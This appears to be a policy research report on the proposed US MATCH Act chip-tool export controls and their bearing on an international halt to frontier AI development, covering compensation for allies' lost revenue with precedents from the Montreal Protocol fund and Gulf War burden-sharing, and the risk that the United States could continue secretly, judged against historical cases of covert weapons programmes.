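To satisfy Washington, an ally would have to refuse licences to export the listed equipment anywhere in China, except to foreign-owned factories. It would also have to stop both selling to and servicing a set of Chinese facilities. These include Chinese toolmakers and any plant connected with Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, or the memory companies CXMT and YMTC. Servicing includes remote software updates, training and advice.

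If an ally did not comply, the United States would have to extend its own controls to that country's exports. Officials could postpone this once, by up to 90 days, only if the ally was already taking concrete steps. They could lift the US controls when the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls. The House text would expire after five years.

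The exception for foreign-owned factories spares Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory in China. Both might gain from the bill, because it would hold back their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose sales, so the costs would be very uneven among allies. CSIS warns that losing Chinese memory supply would raise prices for everyone during a shortage.

Lawmakers have narrowed the bill a little. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that they removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in flash memory at very low temperatures. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron both make these tools. Lawmakers kept the ban on immersion lithography, which matters most to ASML.

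An anonymous legislative guide, *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, describes the Senate version of the MATCH Act as narrower and more diplomatic than the House version, offering allies "positive incentives" before any coercion. The Senate version would cover a tool only if China could not meet 75 percent of its own demand for it, but its controls would have no expiry date.

### Its status in December 2026

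The MATCH Act is not yet law. A House committee approved the House version in April. In July, the managers of the Senate's annual defence bill planned to add the Act to that bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so attaching a measure to one is often the surest way to get the measure passed. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related chip bills.

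A scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore then strengthened the bill's supporters. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) wrote in November that the bill had looked unlikely to pass until the scandal, but now seemed set to be attached to the defence bill. As of 5 December, lawmakers were still trying to attach it and expected a final vote before the end-of-year recess, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

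### Dutch, European and Japanese objections

The Dutch government's main objection is about who decides on chip-equipment controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" beside President Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). He plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Dutch parliament also wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes the letter as part of an unusually coordinated effort.

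The MATCH Act could also cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, roughly all of its business in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉 cites a milder estimate from JPMorgan that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The bank may expect ASML to keep some Chinese customers or sell the machines elsewhere, which seems plausible while the company can't keep up with orders.

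ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese companies build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but CSIS makes the same point. In December 2025, China already told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. But Chinese lithography makers still meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs, so losing ASML would hurt China for years before substitutes were ready.

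Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. 高 reports that the Dutch trade minister had discussed a joint European response with his colleagues, but they had not chosen any measures. France's trade minister had said a week earlier that every EU trade instrument was available. One is a 1996 law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign rules. If the EU applied it to the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break either European or American law.

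Japan faces similar demands, which would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, and it has particular reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned Tokyo against further limits on selling and servicing equipment, and Toyota worried about losing access to minerals it needs for cars. China has already retaliated against the Netherlands. According to CSIS, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure in 2025. China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut factories in Mexico.

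CSIS also argues that neither country can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that includes Russia and decides by consensus. That seems wrong, because both did so in 2023 through ministerial orders that needed no new act of parliament. The main obstacle to faster action is political.

### Compliance, delay and resentment

So far the Dutch have complied every time they were pressured, but late and only in part. Their first two responses took about 11 months each. The MATCH Act would allow five months, or eight with the extension, so at that pace the Netherlands would miss the deadline even if it intended to comply. Its quicker response in 2025 suggests that it could meet the deadline for a short list of equipment. It is unclear whether it would accept a complete ban on immersion machines and servicing.

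The bill would give up an advantage of the earlier approach. By restricting its own toolmakers first, the United States took on a visible cost that it could ask the allies to share. This fits Martin's finding that countries cooperate more when sanctions are costly to the country leading them. But President Trump weakened that example in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Dutch ministers could fairly ask why ASML should stop selling China chipmaking machines while an American company sells it chips.

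The bill would make the American threat more automatic by requiring officials to act when the deadline passed. It would also leave allies unsure whom to bargain with. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told European ministers that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to 高. Reiners expects the White House to keep some discretion over enforcement even if the bill passes, and to use it to protect relations with China. An ally that anticipated this might wait instead of complying. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office has also lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier agreements and has reduced its contact with foreign governments.

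The resentment is probably more about the method than the aim. European governments have become warier of China, and Šefčovič's offer to coordinate would make little sense if they rejected controls outright. It is hard to be sure, because the principle they defend also protects Europe's most valuable technology company. As of early December, the Netherlands had not announced tighter rules in response to the threat, and its first priority was to stop the bill.

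### How far this carries over to a halt

A halt would require a much larger sacrifice from the Netherlands than the MATCH Act would. Under the Act, ASML would lose one country's orders while customers elsewhere wait for machines, whereas a halt would reduce orders of machines for new factories everywhere at once. Compliance with a halt would also be harder to check, because a company can train a forbidden model without shipping anything abroad.

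Allies might find a halt easier to accept than the chip controls in one respect. The controls mainly protect an American lead, and Reiners argues that European governments have no interest in damaging Chinese AI and even benefit from the competition it gives American companies. A halt would protect the Dutch as much as the Americans, though that would persuade the Dutch only if they believed in the danger. The Netherlands signed the September call for control of frontier AI while it was fighting the MATCH Act, so it evidently does not object to every limit on AI.

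If China stayed outside the coalition, members would also have to deny it chipmaking machines. The Dutch would then lose their Chinese customers as well as the orders they would lose elsewhere because of the halt.

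## Compensating members for lost revenue

The Netherlands could ask its allies to pay for the orders that ASML would lose, and South Korea and Taiwan could ask for more. Such a side payment, in money or some other benefit, would leave a member no worse off for joining a halt and complying with it. No published halt proposal appears to include a plan for side payments. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions in reserve, but they do not list payment for lost sales as an inducement.

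### Why revenue overstates the loss

A company that loses $10 billion of sales also stops paying for the materials, electricity and labour that those sales would have needed. If these avoidable costs come to half of revenue, the sales would have left a profit of $5 billion. The company can probably find other work for some of its idle capacity. If 40 percent of that capacity can earn the same profit elsewhere, the company recovers $2 billion and its real loss is $3 billion. In general,

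C = R × m × u

where C is the compensation due for a year, R is the lost revenue, m is the profit margin on it, and u is the share of the capacity that the company cannot redeploy. Here $10 billion × 50% × 60% = $3 billion. A coalition that paid the full $10 billion would leave the company $7 billion richer than if there had been no halt.

The operating margin in a company's published accounts is usually too low to use as m, because accountants deduct depreciation, a yearly share of what the company's machines cost. An owner cannot avoid that cost by switching a machine off, so the calculation of m should deduct only the costs that stop when the work stops. The formula also assumes that redeployed capacity earns as much as before. If it earned half as much in the example, the company would recover only $1 billion, and the payment would have to rise to $4 billion.

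Payments should end when the equipment would have worn out, which for AI chips might take about five years. After that, the halt no longer keeps usable equipment idle and only prevents the company from carrying out its plans.

### A memory maker and a data centre

SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about 418 trillion over a year. Suppose a quarter of this comes from memory for training clusters, and a halt cancels all of those sales and no others. The company's operating margin of about 80 percent can be used as m, although it is slightly too low for the reason just given. Suppose also that, because memory is scarce, the company could resell four-fifths of the cancelled output at the same price for inference servers, phones and computers.

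The data centre example is an invented operator with 200 megawatts of chips, the size of the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus. It earns $2 billion a year, 40 percent from customers who train models and 60 percent from inference. The halt ends the training contracts without cancellation fees. Leaving chips idle saves the operator 15 percent of the lost revenue, mostly in electricity, so m is 85 percent. Inference demand grows by 30 percent a year at unchanged prices, and the operator gets its share of the growth. On average, 78 percent of its training chips would be idle in the first year, 27 percent in the second and none after that.

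| | SK hynix | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 418 trillion won | $2 billion |
| Lost training revenue, R | 105 trillion won | $0.8 billion |
| Lost inference revenue | None | None |
| Margin, m | 80% | 85% |
| Share not redeployed, u | 20% | 78%, then 27% |
| Compensation, C | 16.7 trillion won a year (about $13 billion) | $0.53 billion, then $0.18 billion |

The definition of the margin matters most for the data centre. If its accounts showed an operating margin of 25 percent after depreciation, a coalition that based compensation on that figure would pay about $0.21 billion over the two years instead of about $0.72 billion. The operator would still have to repay the money it borrowed for the chips.

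The weakest assumption for SK hynix is the share of sales that goes to training, because a memory maker often doesn't know how its customers use the chips. Each additional 10 percentage points of sales attributed to training would add 6.7 trillion won a year to the company's claim. Any sales that its five-year supply agreements still guaranteed would reduce the claim.

SK hynix could lose far more from falling prices than from cancelled orders. If the halt ended the memory shortage and prices fell by 30 percent, the company would lose another 119 trillion won a year on the memory it still sold, about seven times the payment in the table. The formula leaves out this loss. There is a case for that, since buyers would gain what SK hynix lost and the shortage might have ended anyway. But many of those buyers are American, and the Korean government would be unlikely to accept that their gains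 offset Korea's loss.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

Since 1991, parties to the Montreal Protocol have used similar principles to pay companies to give up ozone-destroying chemicals. Developed countries finance the treaty's Multilateral Fund, and developing countries receive the money. The fund's total income had reached $5.06 billion by May 2025, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

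The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears by obeying the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes the cost of idle factories, unless converted or new capacity replaces them. Assessors must consider whether a plant has other uses, subtract any savings, and avoid counting the same cost twice. The Fund supports higher running costs only for a transition period. These rules come close to the formula because they exclude avoidable costs and capacity a company can redeploy.

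In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate, to the treaty. UNEP describes the terms that the Fund's committee has since agreed:

- A producer that closes a plant can claim lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling.
- Capacity that a company added after a cut-off date does not qualify. The date is 1 January 2020 for one group of developing countries and 1 January 2024 for another.
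- Manufacturers that use HFCs face a maximum payment for each kilogram they eliminate, such as $13.76 for domestic refrigerators and $9 for foam.
- Small companies in some industries can receive 32 or 40 percent more than the usual maximum.

An AI coalition could copy the maximum payments by setting a fixed sum for each idle chip of a given model, so it wouldn't have to audit every data centre. But it would have to settle its rules faster than the committee, which discussed the HFC rules from 2017 until December 2024 and still left some questions open. Rules of this kind are also hard to change afterwards. The list of payable costs was supposedly indicative, but it had "acquired the force of law", according to a proposal to widen it published by the Ozone Secretariat.

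Seven donor and seven recipient countries sit on the committee that approves projects. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group, so neither can impose its terms on the other.

### Who decides how much is enough

All the parties settle the size of the Fund every three years, and donors and recipients disagreed in the latest round. In May 2026 the treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. At a July meeting, the United States objected that the panel had costed "maximalist" scenarios. Canada, Japan and the EU wanted estimates based on actual consumption of the chemicals instead of the maximum the treaty allows. China, Indonesia and others wanted the Fund to match the needs the panel identified, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary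 report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the panel lowered its range slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November, the parties agreed on $695 million. According to the Ozone Secretariat, only $360 million of this was new money, and $335 million was left over from earlier years. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the sum did not match real needs.

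The recipients got 57 percent of the panel's lowest estimate. New contributions fell by about a third from the $525.6 million agreed for 2024–2026. The large unspent amount gives the donors a reasonable defence, because Australia and the United States had argued in July that the previous budget far exceeded what countries needed. It could also mean that projects started late, in which case the costs will still have to be paid.

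Some donors have also failed to pay what they owed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Note on the status of the Multilateral Fund* put unpaid contributions for 1991–1996 at $151 million, or 22 percent. More than half of that was for 1996 and may have just been late, but about 12 percent of the contributions for earlier years was still unpaid. Poland owed $2.9 million, nearly all of it for years before the country ratified the amendment that created the Fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Arrears to the Multilateral Fund*.

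By 2025 the Fund's projects had nevertheless eliminated about 499,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying substances, weighted by the damage they do, which was slightly more than planned. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the sums were small. In 34 years the Fund received less than half of what SK hynix would be paid in one year in the example above.

### Paying for the Gulf War

The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 involved sums closer to what a halt might need. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations imposed a trade embargo on Iraq, and the United States led the force that drove the Iraqis out. Allies pledged the United States about $54 billion in cash, equipment and transport. They had paid $50.5 billion (94 percent) by mid-November 1991, according to GAO's *Allied Burden Sharing Efforts* (1991). The main contributors were Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the UAE, Japan, Germany and South Korea.

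The United States asked its allies to cover only incremental costs, so it did not charge them for soldiers' ordinary pay or for ships it already owned. The White House budget office estimated that the operation needed $47.5 billion. *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1991), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, found this too high because it included excessive maintenance, the replacement of munitions that the forces could recover, and purchases that the military had cancelled because the war was short. The report concluded that the United States would not need the $15 billion that Congress had set aside, because $48.3 billion in foreign cash was on the way.

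GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* update of May 1992 contradicted that conclusion, finding that the contributions would not fully cover the estimated cost. The Pentagon eventually put the incremental cost at about $61 billion, so the allies paid nearly nine-tenths of it.

Contributors paid partly under pressure. In September 1990 the US House of Representatives voted 370 to 53 to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Japan paid the full cost of keeping them there. Japan later pledged $9 billion towards the Gulf War but budgeted it in yen, which then lost value against the dollar. American officials complained, and in July 1991 Japan agreed to add about $500 million.

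Countries that lost trade because of the embargo fared worse than the United States. GAO's *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991) records that the European Community and 24 countries pledged $16.1 billion to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and others. The United States also cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. But 21 states, including Jordan, India and Uruguay, told the United Nations that they had lost a combined total of more than $30 billion. The UN's sanctions committee could recommend help for them but had no money to give. Donors concentrated their aid on the three countries that mattered most to the military campaign, and Washington cut its aid to Yemen, which had voted against the war.

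The United States could bill its allies because it provided most of the forces, whereas Uruguay could only ask for payment. A small member of a halt coalition could expect to be treated like Uruguay if it relied on goodwill. Members with little leverage should therefore want a written formula for compensation before they join.

### Cash and its substitutes

A coalition could pay in several ways, and most of them would suit some members better than others.

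| Form of payment | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Any member with a measurable loss | Legislatures have to approve it |
| Purchase guarantee | South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands | Factories may make goods nobody needs |
| Access to existing models | European countries and Japan | The supplier can withdraw it |
| Tariff relief | South Korea, Japan | It benefits the wrong companies |
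| Security guarantee | Taiwan and the Gulf states | NATO members already have one |

Under a purchase guarantee, the coalition would promise to buy a certain quantity of memory at a minimum price if commercial orders fell short. Nobody would have to predict how fast inference will grow, because the coalition would buy only what the market didn't. If memory sold commercially for less than the minimum, the coalition could also pay the difference, which would cover losses from falling prices that the formula leaves out. The minimum would have to be well below today's prices, or the coalition would be guaranteeing unusually high profits. Inspectors would also have to keep track of any chips the coalition bought and stored.

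Access to existing models would cost little to provide, since the models are already built. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a MIRI researcher, makes the comparison with nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to civil nuclear power, which the speaker calls a sort of compensation. Dennis and Manning, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list stronger international partnerships among the reasons for spreading AI's benefits. But cheaper access to Claude or ChatGPT would not compensate ASML's shareholders. European governments would also trust the promise of access less because of the June cut-off.

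Tariff relief avoids a yearly vote on spending, but it would help the wrong companies. If Washington cut its duties on Korean cars, Hyundai would gain and SK hynix would not, so Seoul would have to tax Hyundai and pay SK hynix. A later president could also restore the duties.

A government that fears invasion may value security guarantees more than money. But they are a poor form of compensation because nobody can say how much memory-chip revenue an American promise to defend Taiwan would offset. If defence depended on compliance with the halt, a dispute over one data centre could also make an attack more likely.

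### Dividing the bill

If members paid in proportion to national income, the United States would pay roughly two-thirds of the total in a coalition with South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress might demand a cap like those the United States has elsewhere. The Multilateral Fund based its shares on the scale for UN dues, but capped the US share at 25 percent and raised the other contributors' shares to cover the gap. This raised Russia's share for 1994–1996 from 6.7 to 7.7 percent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Trust Fund for the Multilateral Fund*. The same cap in this coalition would leave the other seven members paying 75 percent of the cost, and since they would also have many of the largest claims, they would largely be compensating themselves.

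Dividing the cost according to how much each member benefits seems fairer, but nobody can measure how much a country gains from a disaster that does not happen. Each government would have reason to play down its fear of superintelligence to pay less. The costs of the Gulf War were divided in roughly this way because the benefits were obvious. Kuwait regained its independence, Saudi Arabia no longer faced an Iraqi army on its border, and Japan and Germany needed the oil.

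A levy on past AI profits would fall on the main claimants for compensation, though it would appeal to people who think the companies that built the danger should pay to stop it. A 20 percent levy on SK hynix's annual profit, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about 67 trillion won, four times the compensation due to the company in the example, so South Korea would do better to stay out of the coalition. The levy would also raise nothing from any frontier developer that had made losses while building the most dangerous models.

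A charge on profits made during the halt would be easier to defend, because the owners of the best existing models would not have to pay to train successors and no competitor could overtake them with a stronger model. Most of these companies are American, so the charge would also raise the American share of the funding. Combining it with contributions based on national income, with no cap on the American contribution, seems the most workable division, though it would be hard to get through Congress.

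### Inflated claims and rewards for racing

Both precedents suggest that claimants will ask for too much. Companies could also create losses in order to be paid for them. Under a climate scheme linked to the Kyoto Protocol, refrigerant makers in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product that is a powerful greenhouse gas. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some plants had reason to make extra refrigerant so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

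A coalition could prevent the worst of this by setting a cut-off date before negotiations become public, so that a company gains nothing by rushing to build. It could base payments on accounts that auditors had already signed, pay in instalments, and reclaim money if capacity turned out to be in use. These measures would not settle what share of SK hynix's sales went to training. A purchase guarantee has an advantage here, because the seller's payment would not depend on its own forecast.

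Another objection is that compensation rewards recklessness. A country that built large training clusters could claim billions, while one that held back for safety would get nothing. This is unfair, but the payment is for future restraint, which only countries with something to stop can offer. The Multilateral Fund accepted the same unfairness when it agreed to pay companies that had switched to HFCs, often with its own earlier support, to switch again. It also gave equal terms to companies that had made the first switch at their own expense, so they did not lose by acting early.

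A halt coalition could pay for idle equipment and displaced workers but not for the profits that a laboratory hoped to make from superintelligence, which would limit the reward for having raced. Countries that never raced could receive better access to existing models. This would probably not satisfy them completely, but the halt would also make them safer.

### Missed payments and the value of a lead

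Allies paid for the Gulf War quickly because the war was short and they had to pay only once. A halt could last for decades, and legislatures often tire of foreign commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* attributes UN budget shortfalls mainly to unpaid dues, particularly from the United States, and notes that Congress has tied payments to reforms. Voluntary funds can fall even further short. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received about $50.2 million at the COP31 climate summit in November, a sixth of its yearly target. The United States and Britain made no new pledges, according to EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31* (2026).

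The best protection is to collect most of the money before the halt begins. Members could pay the first five years' compensation into a jointly controlled account, or hand over promissory notes, which the Multilateral Fund accepts alongside cash. Five years would cover most of the equipment that the halt made idle. But a payment discourages cheating only while a member can still lose it, so the incentive to comply would disappear once the account was empty, even though the temptation to build a stronger model remained.

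The hardest objection to answer is that no coalition could afford to match what a member might gain from leading in AI. If an ally thinks it has a 5 percent chance of winning a lead worth $10 trillion, its expected gain is $500 billion, about 40 times the yearly payment to SK hynix. A larger country could estimate both its chance of winning and the value of the lead to be much higher.

But a halt would take that prospect away from everyone, so the ally would also escape the much likelier outcome in which somebody else wins. The ally should also subtract the danger of the race. If it thinks a race carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost it more than $5 trillion, its expected loss exceeds its expected gain, and it needs no payment for giving up the lead. But a government sceptical of that danger would probably still want more than its allies could raise.

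Compensation makes most sense for suppliers such as South Korea and the Netherlands, which would mainly lose ordinary business revenue. The United States has a real chance of winning the AI race and would be the largest contributor to any compensation fund, so its allies could not pay it to halt.

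## The fear that the United States would continue in secret

Since its allies could not pay the United States to halt, they would have to trust it or verify that it had stopped. It would be the hardest member to check and have the most to gain from cheating. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group could identify, compared with 15 percent for China. The United States also has the strongest developers and a large system of classified laboratories. A secret lead would be worth more during a halt than during a race because everyone else would have stopped. After four years, a hidden team working at a quarter of the normal pace would be a year of normal progress ahead.

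### What allies cannot see today

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that encrypts information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies had told the US government and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when". They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, which is sensible because criminals could use the details. But American companies have models with great strategic value, and foreigners learn what those models can do when the companies and Washington decide to tell them.

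The US government often sees new models before its allies do. In June President Trump ordered a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the vetting as mandatory, but the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary under the order. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, while federal agencies tested it.

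American forces also use frontier models on secret networks. Anthropic's Claude was the first, in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September. Soldiers using Maven, the command and intelligence analysis system, now had ChatGPT and Grok.

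A halt would allow all of this, because running a finished model is inference. But the Pentagon also uses versions tuned for government work. That tuning may involve further training, and an ally has no way to find out how much.

The Pentagon has also become less open about who runs its AI programmes. In autumn 2026 it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. The new name does not mark a technical advance, but under a halt Washington would be asking its allies to believe that it had stopped building superintelligence while its military had an office of that name.

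### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that receive the ratification documents, according to Ampeid's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union was therefore in breach from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975.

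The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. Western governments suspected the programme existed, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had no inside witness until October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

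A government can therefore help to write a ban, act as one of its official guardians and violate it on a huge scale for at least 17 years. The case is weaker evidence about a halt with inspections, because the convention had none. Britain's draft had included on-site checks and a ban on research, and the Americans and Soviets removed both. The Soviet Union also had no free press and no companies that could take the government to court.

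President Nixon ended the US germ-weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States did stop. But the FBI and the US Army were running a disinformation campaign against Soviet intelligence, and a double agent kept telling Moscow that the programme continued in secret. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the messages did not influence the Soviet decision. The party documents he cites contain no reference to the messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and cannot show what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

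During a halt, an American agency might hint to Beijing that it had a secret model, hoping to deter China from building one. Allies who picked up the hint could not tell whether the agency was bluffing or had broken the halt.

### American projects that went undeclared

In September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret American projects:

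- In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, and ran it with harmless substitutes for anthrax.
- Under Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to engineer a more potent anthrax to find out whether its vaccine still worked.

According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), the United States had left these projects out of its declarations, though it had declared its other biodefence work in more detail than many countries did. In December 2001 journalists learned that it had also left out a project, begun in the early 1990s, in which Army scientists in Utah had made small amounts of powdered anthrax.

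The convention allows protective research without defining it. Government lawyers approved Clear Vision as defensive, although a State Department official argued that the convention forbade even a partial model of a germ bomb. The Pentagon did not report its germ factory to the White House, and nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal".

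Six weeks before the story appeared, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. International teams would have made up to 120 random visits a year, with no more than seven in any country. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a small weapons site and that visits could expose companies' secrets. They also argued that complete declarations of biodefence work would reveal American vulnerabilities, but that if countries could leave things out, a cheat could hide a weapons programme among the omissions.

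These were serious objections, and several other countries shared some of them. But officials also told Miller and her colleagues that keeping the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. The European Union and Australia disagreed with Washington that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. In December, two hours before a review conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. It had not warned the Europeans, who then refused to attend a meeting of Western countries with the Americans.

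Nothing in this record shows that the United States went back to making germ weapons. The projects were small, and Bacchus cost $1.6 million. But I think a breach of an AI halt would be more likely to begin with a small project like these than with a president's decision to cheat. An agency could train a forbidden model to learn what a Chinese one might do, and its lawyers could call the work defensive. The president could then deny it to allies in good faith because nobody had told him.

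### How Britain lost access to the bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in Quebec to cooperate. A later understanding extended this cooperation beyond the war. When Britain sent Washington a photocopy of it, Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, doubted that it was genuine, according to UK Defence Journal. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, then cut off Britain and Canada. The senators who passed it had not seen the wartime agreement. Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if they had, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

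Britain instead built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, as Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* records. Congress amended the 1946 Act in 1958, and on 3 July that year the two governments signed the agreement under which they still share nuclear weapons information, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *the mutual defense agreement*. The historian Baylis writes that President Eisenhower thought the Act was a mistake, and that American scientists and officials worked with British ones to undo it.

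Congress cut Britain off by public law, so this case is not evidence that Washington would continue in secret. It does show that Congress can cancel a president's private promise. Allies may also draw a lesson from it that is unhelpful for a halt, because Britain regained access just eight months after testing a hydrogen bomb. The test may not have been decisive, since the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington a month earlier, but an ally that believed it was would want to keep a frontier laboratory in reserve.

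### Spying on allied leaders

In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted the mobile phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, apparently since 2002. The White House said it was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but did not deny having done so before. In 2015 WikiLeaks published documents indicating that the NSA had also spied on three French presidents. German prosecutors dropped their investigation that year because they could not prove the phone-tapping in court. It also emerged that Germany's own foreign intelligence service had spied on friendly governments.

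Spying on an ally does not violate an arms agreement, so it is weak evidence that the United States would break a halt. It does show that the United States will hide from an ally something that would infuriate it. It also points to an imbalance within the coalition, because the NSA could probably learn a good deal about a secret laboratory in South Korea, while South Korea would struggle to learn as much about one in Nevada.

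### How long a secret project could last

The case for trusting the United States is that a large secret would be hard to keep there. AI researchers change employers often, and many are foreign nationals. Large data centres draw as much power as cities, Congress controls the budget, and investors read company accounts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an American company can refuse its government and sue it.

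Past secrets do tend to come out, but slowly:

| Secret | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet breach of the germ-weapons ban | 1975 | 1989, to Western governments | 14 | A defector |
| NSA targeting of Merkel's phone | 2002 | 2013 | 11 | Leaked documents |
| Powdered anthrax in Utah | Early 1990s | 2001 | About 10 | The search for whoever posted anthrax to politicians and journalists |
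| CIA copy of a germ bomb | 1997 | 2001 | 4 | Journalists |

The table probably understates how long secrets last, because it cannot include any that are still hidden.

At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run a thousand times larger than the draft's upper limit in about four months. Even the shortest-lived secret in the table lasted long enough for about twelve such runs. The research needed between runs would slow a cheater down, because it takes longer and involves more people. A leak after two or three years might therefore still come in time to stop a project, but an ally could not count on it.

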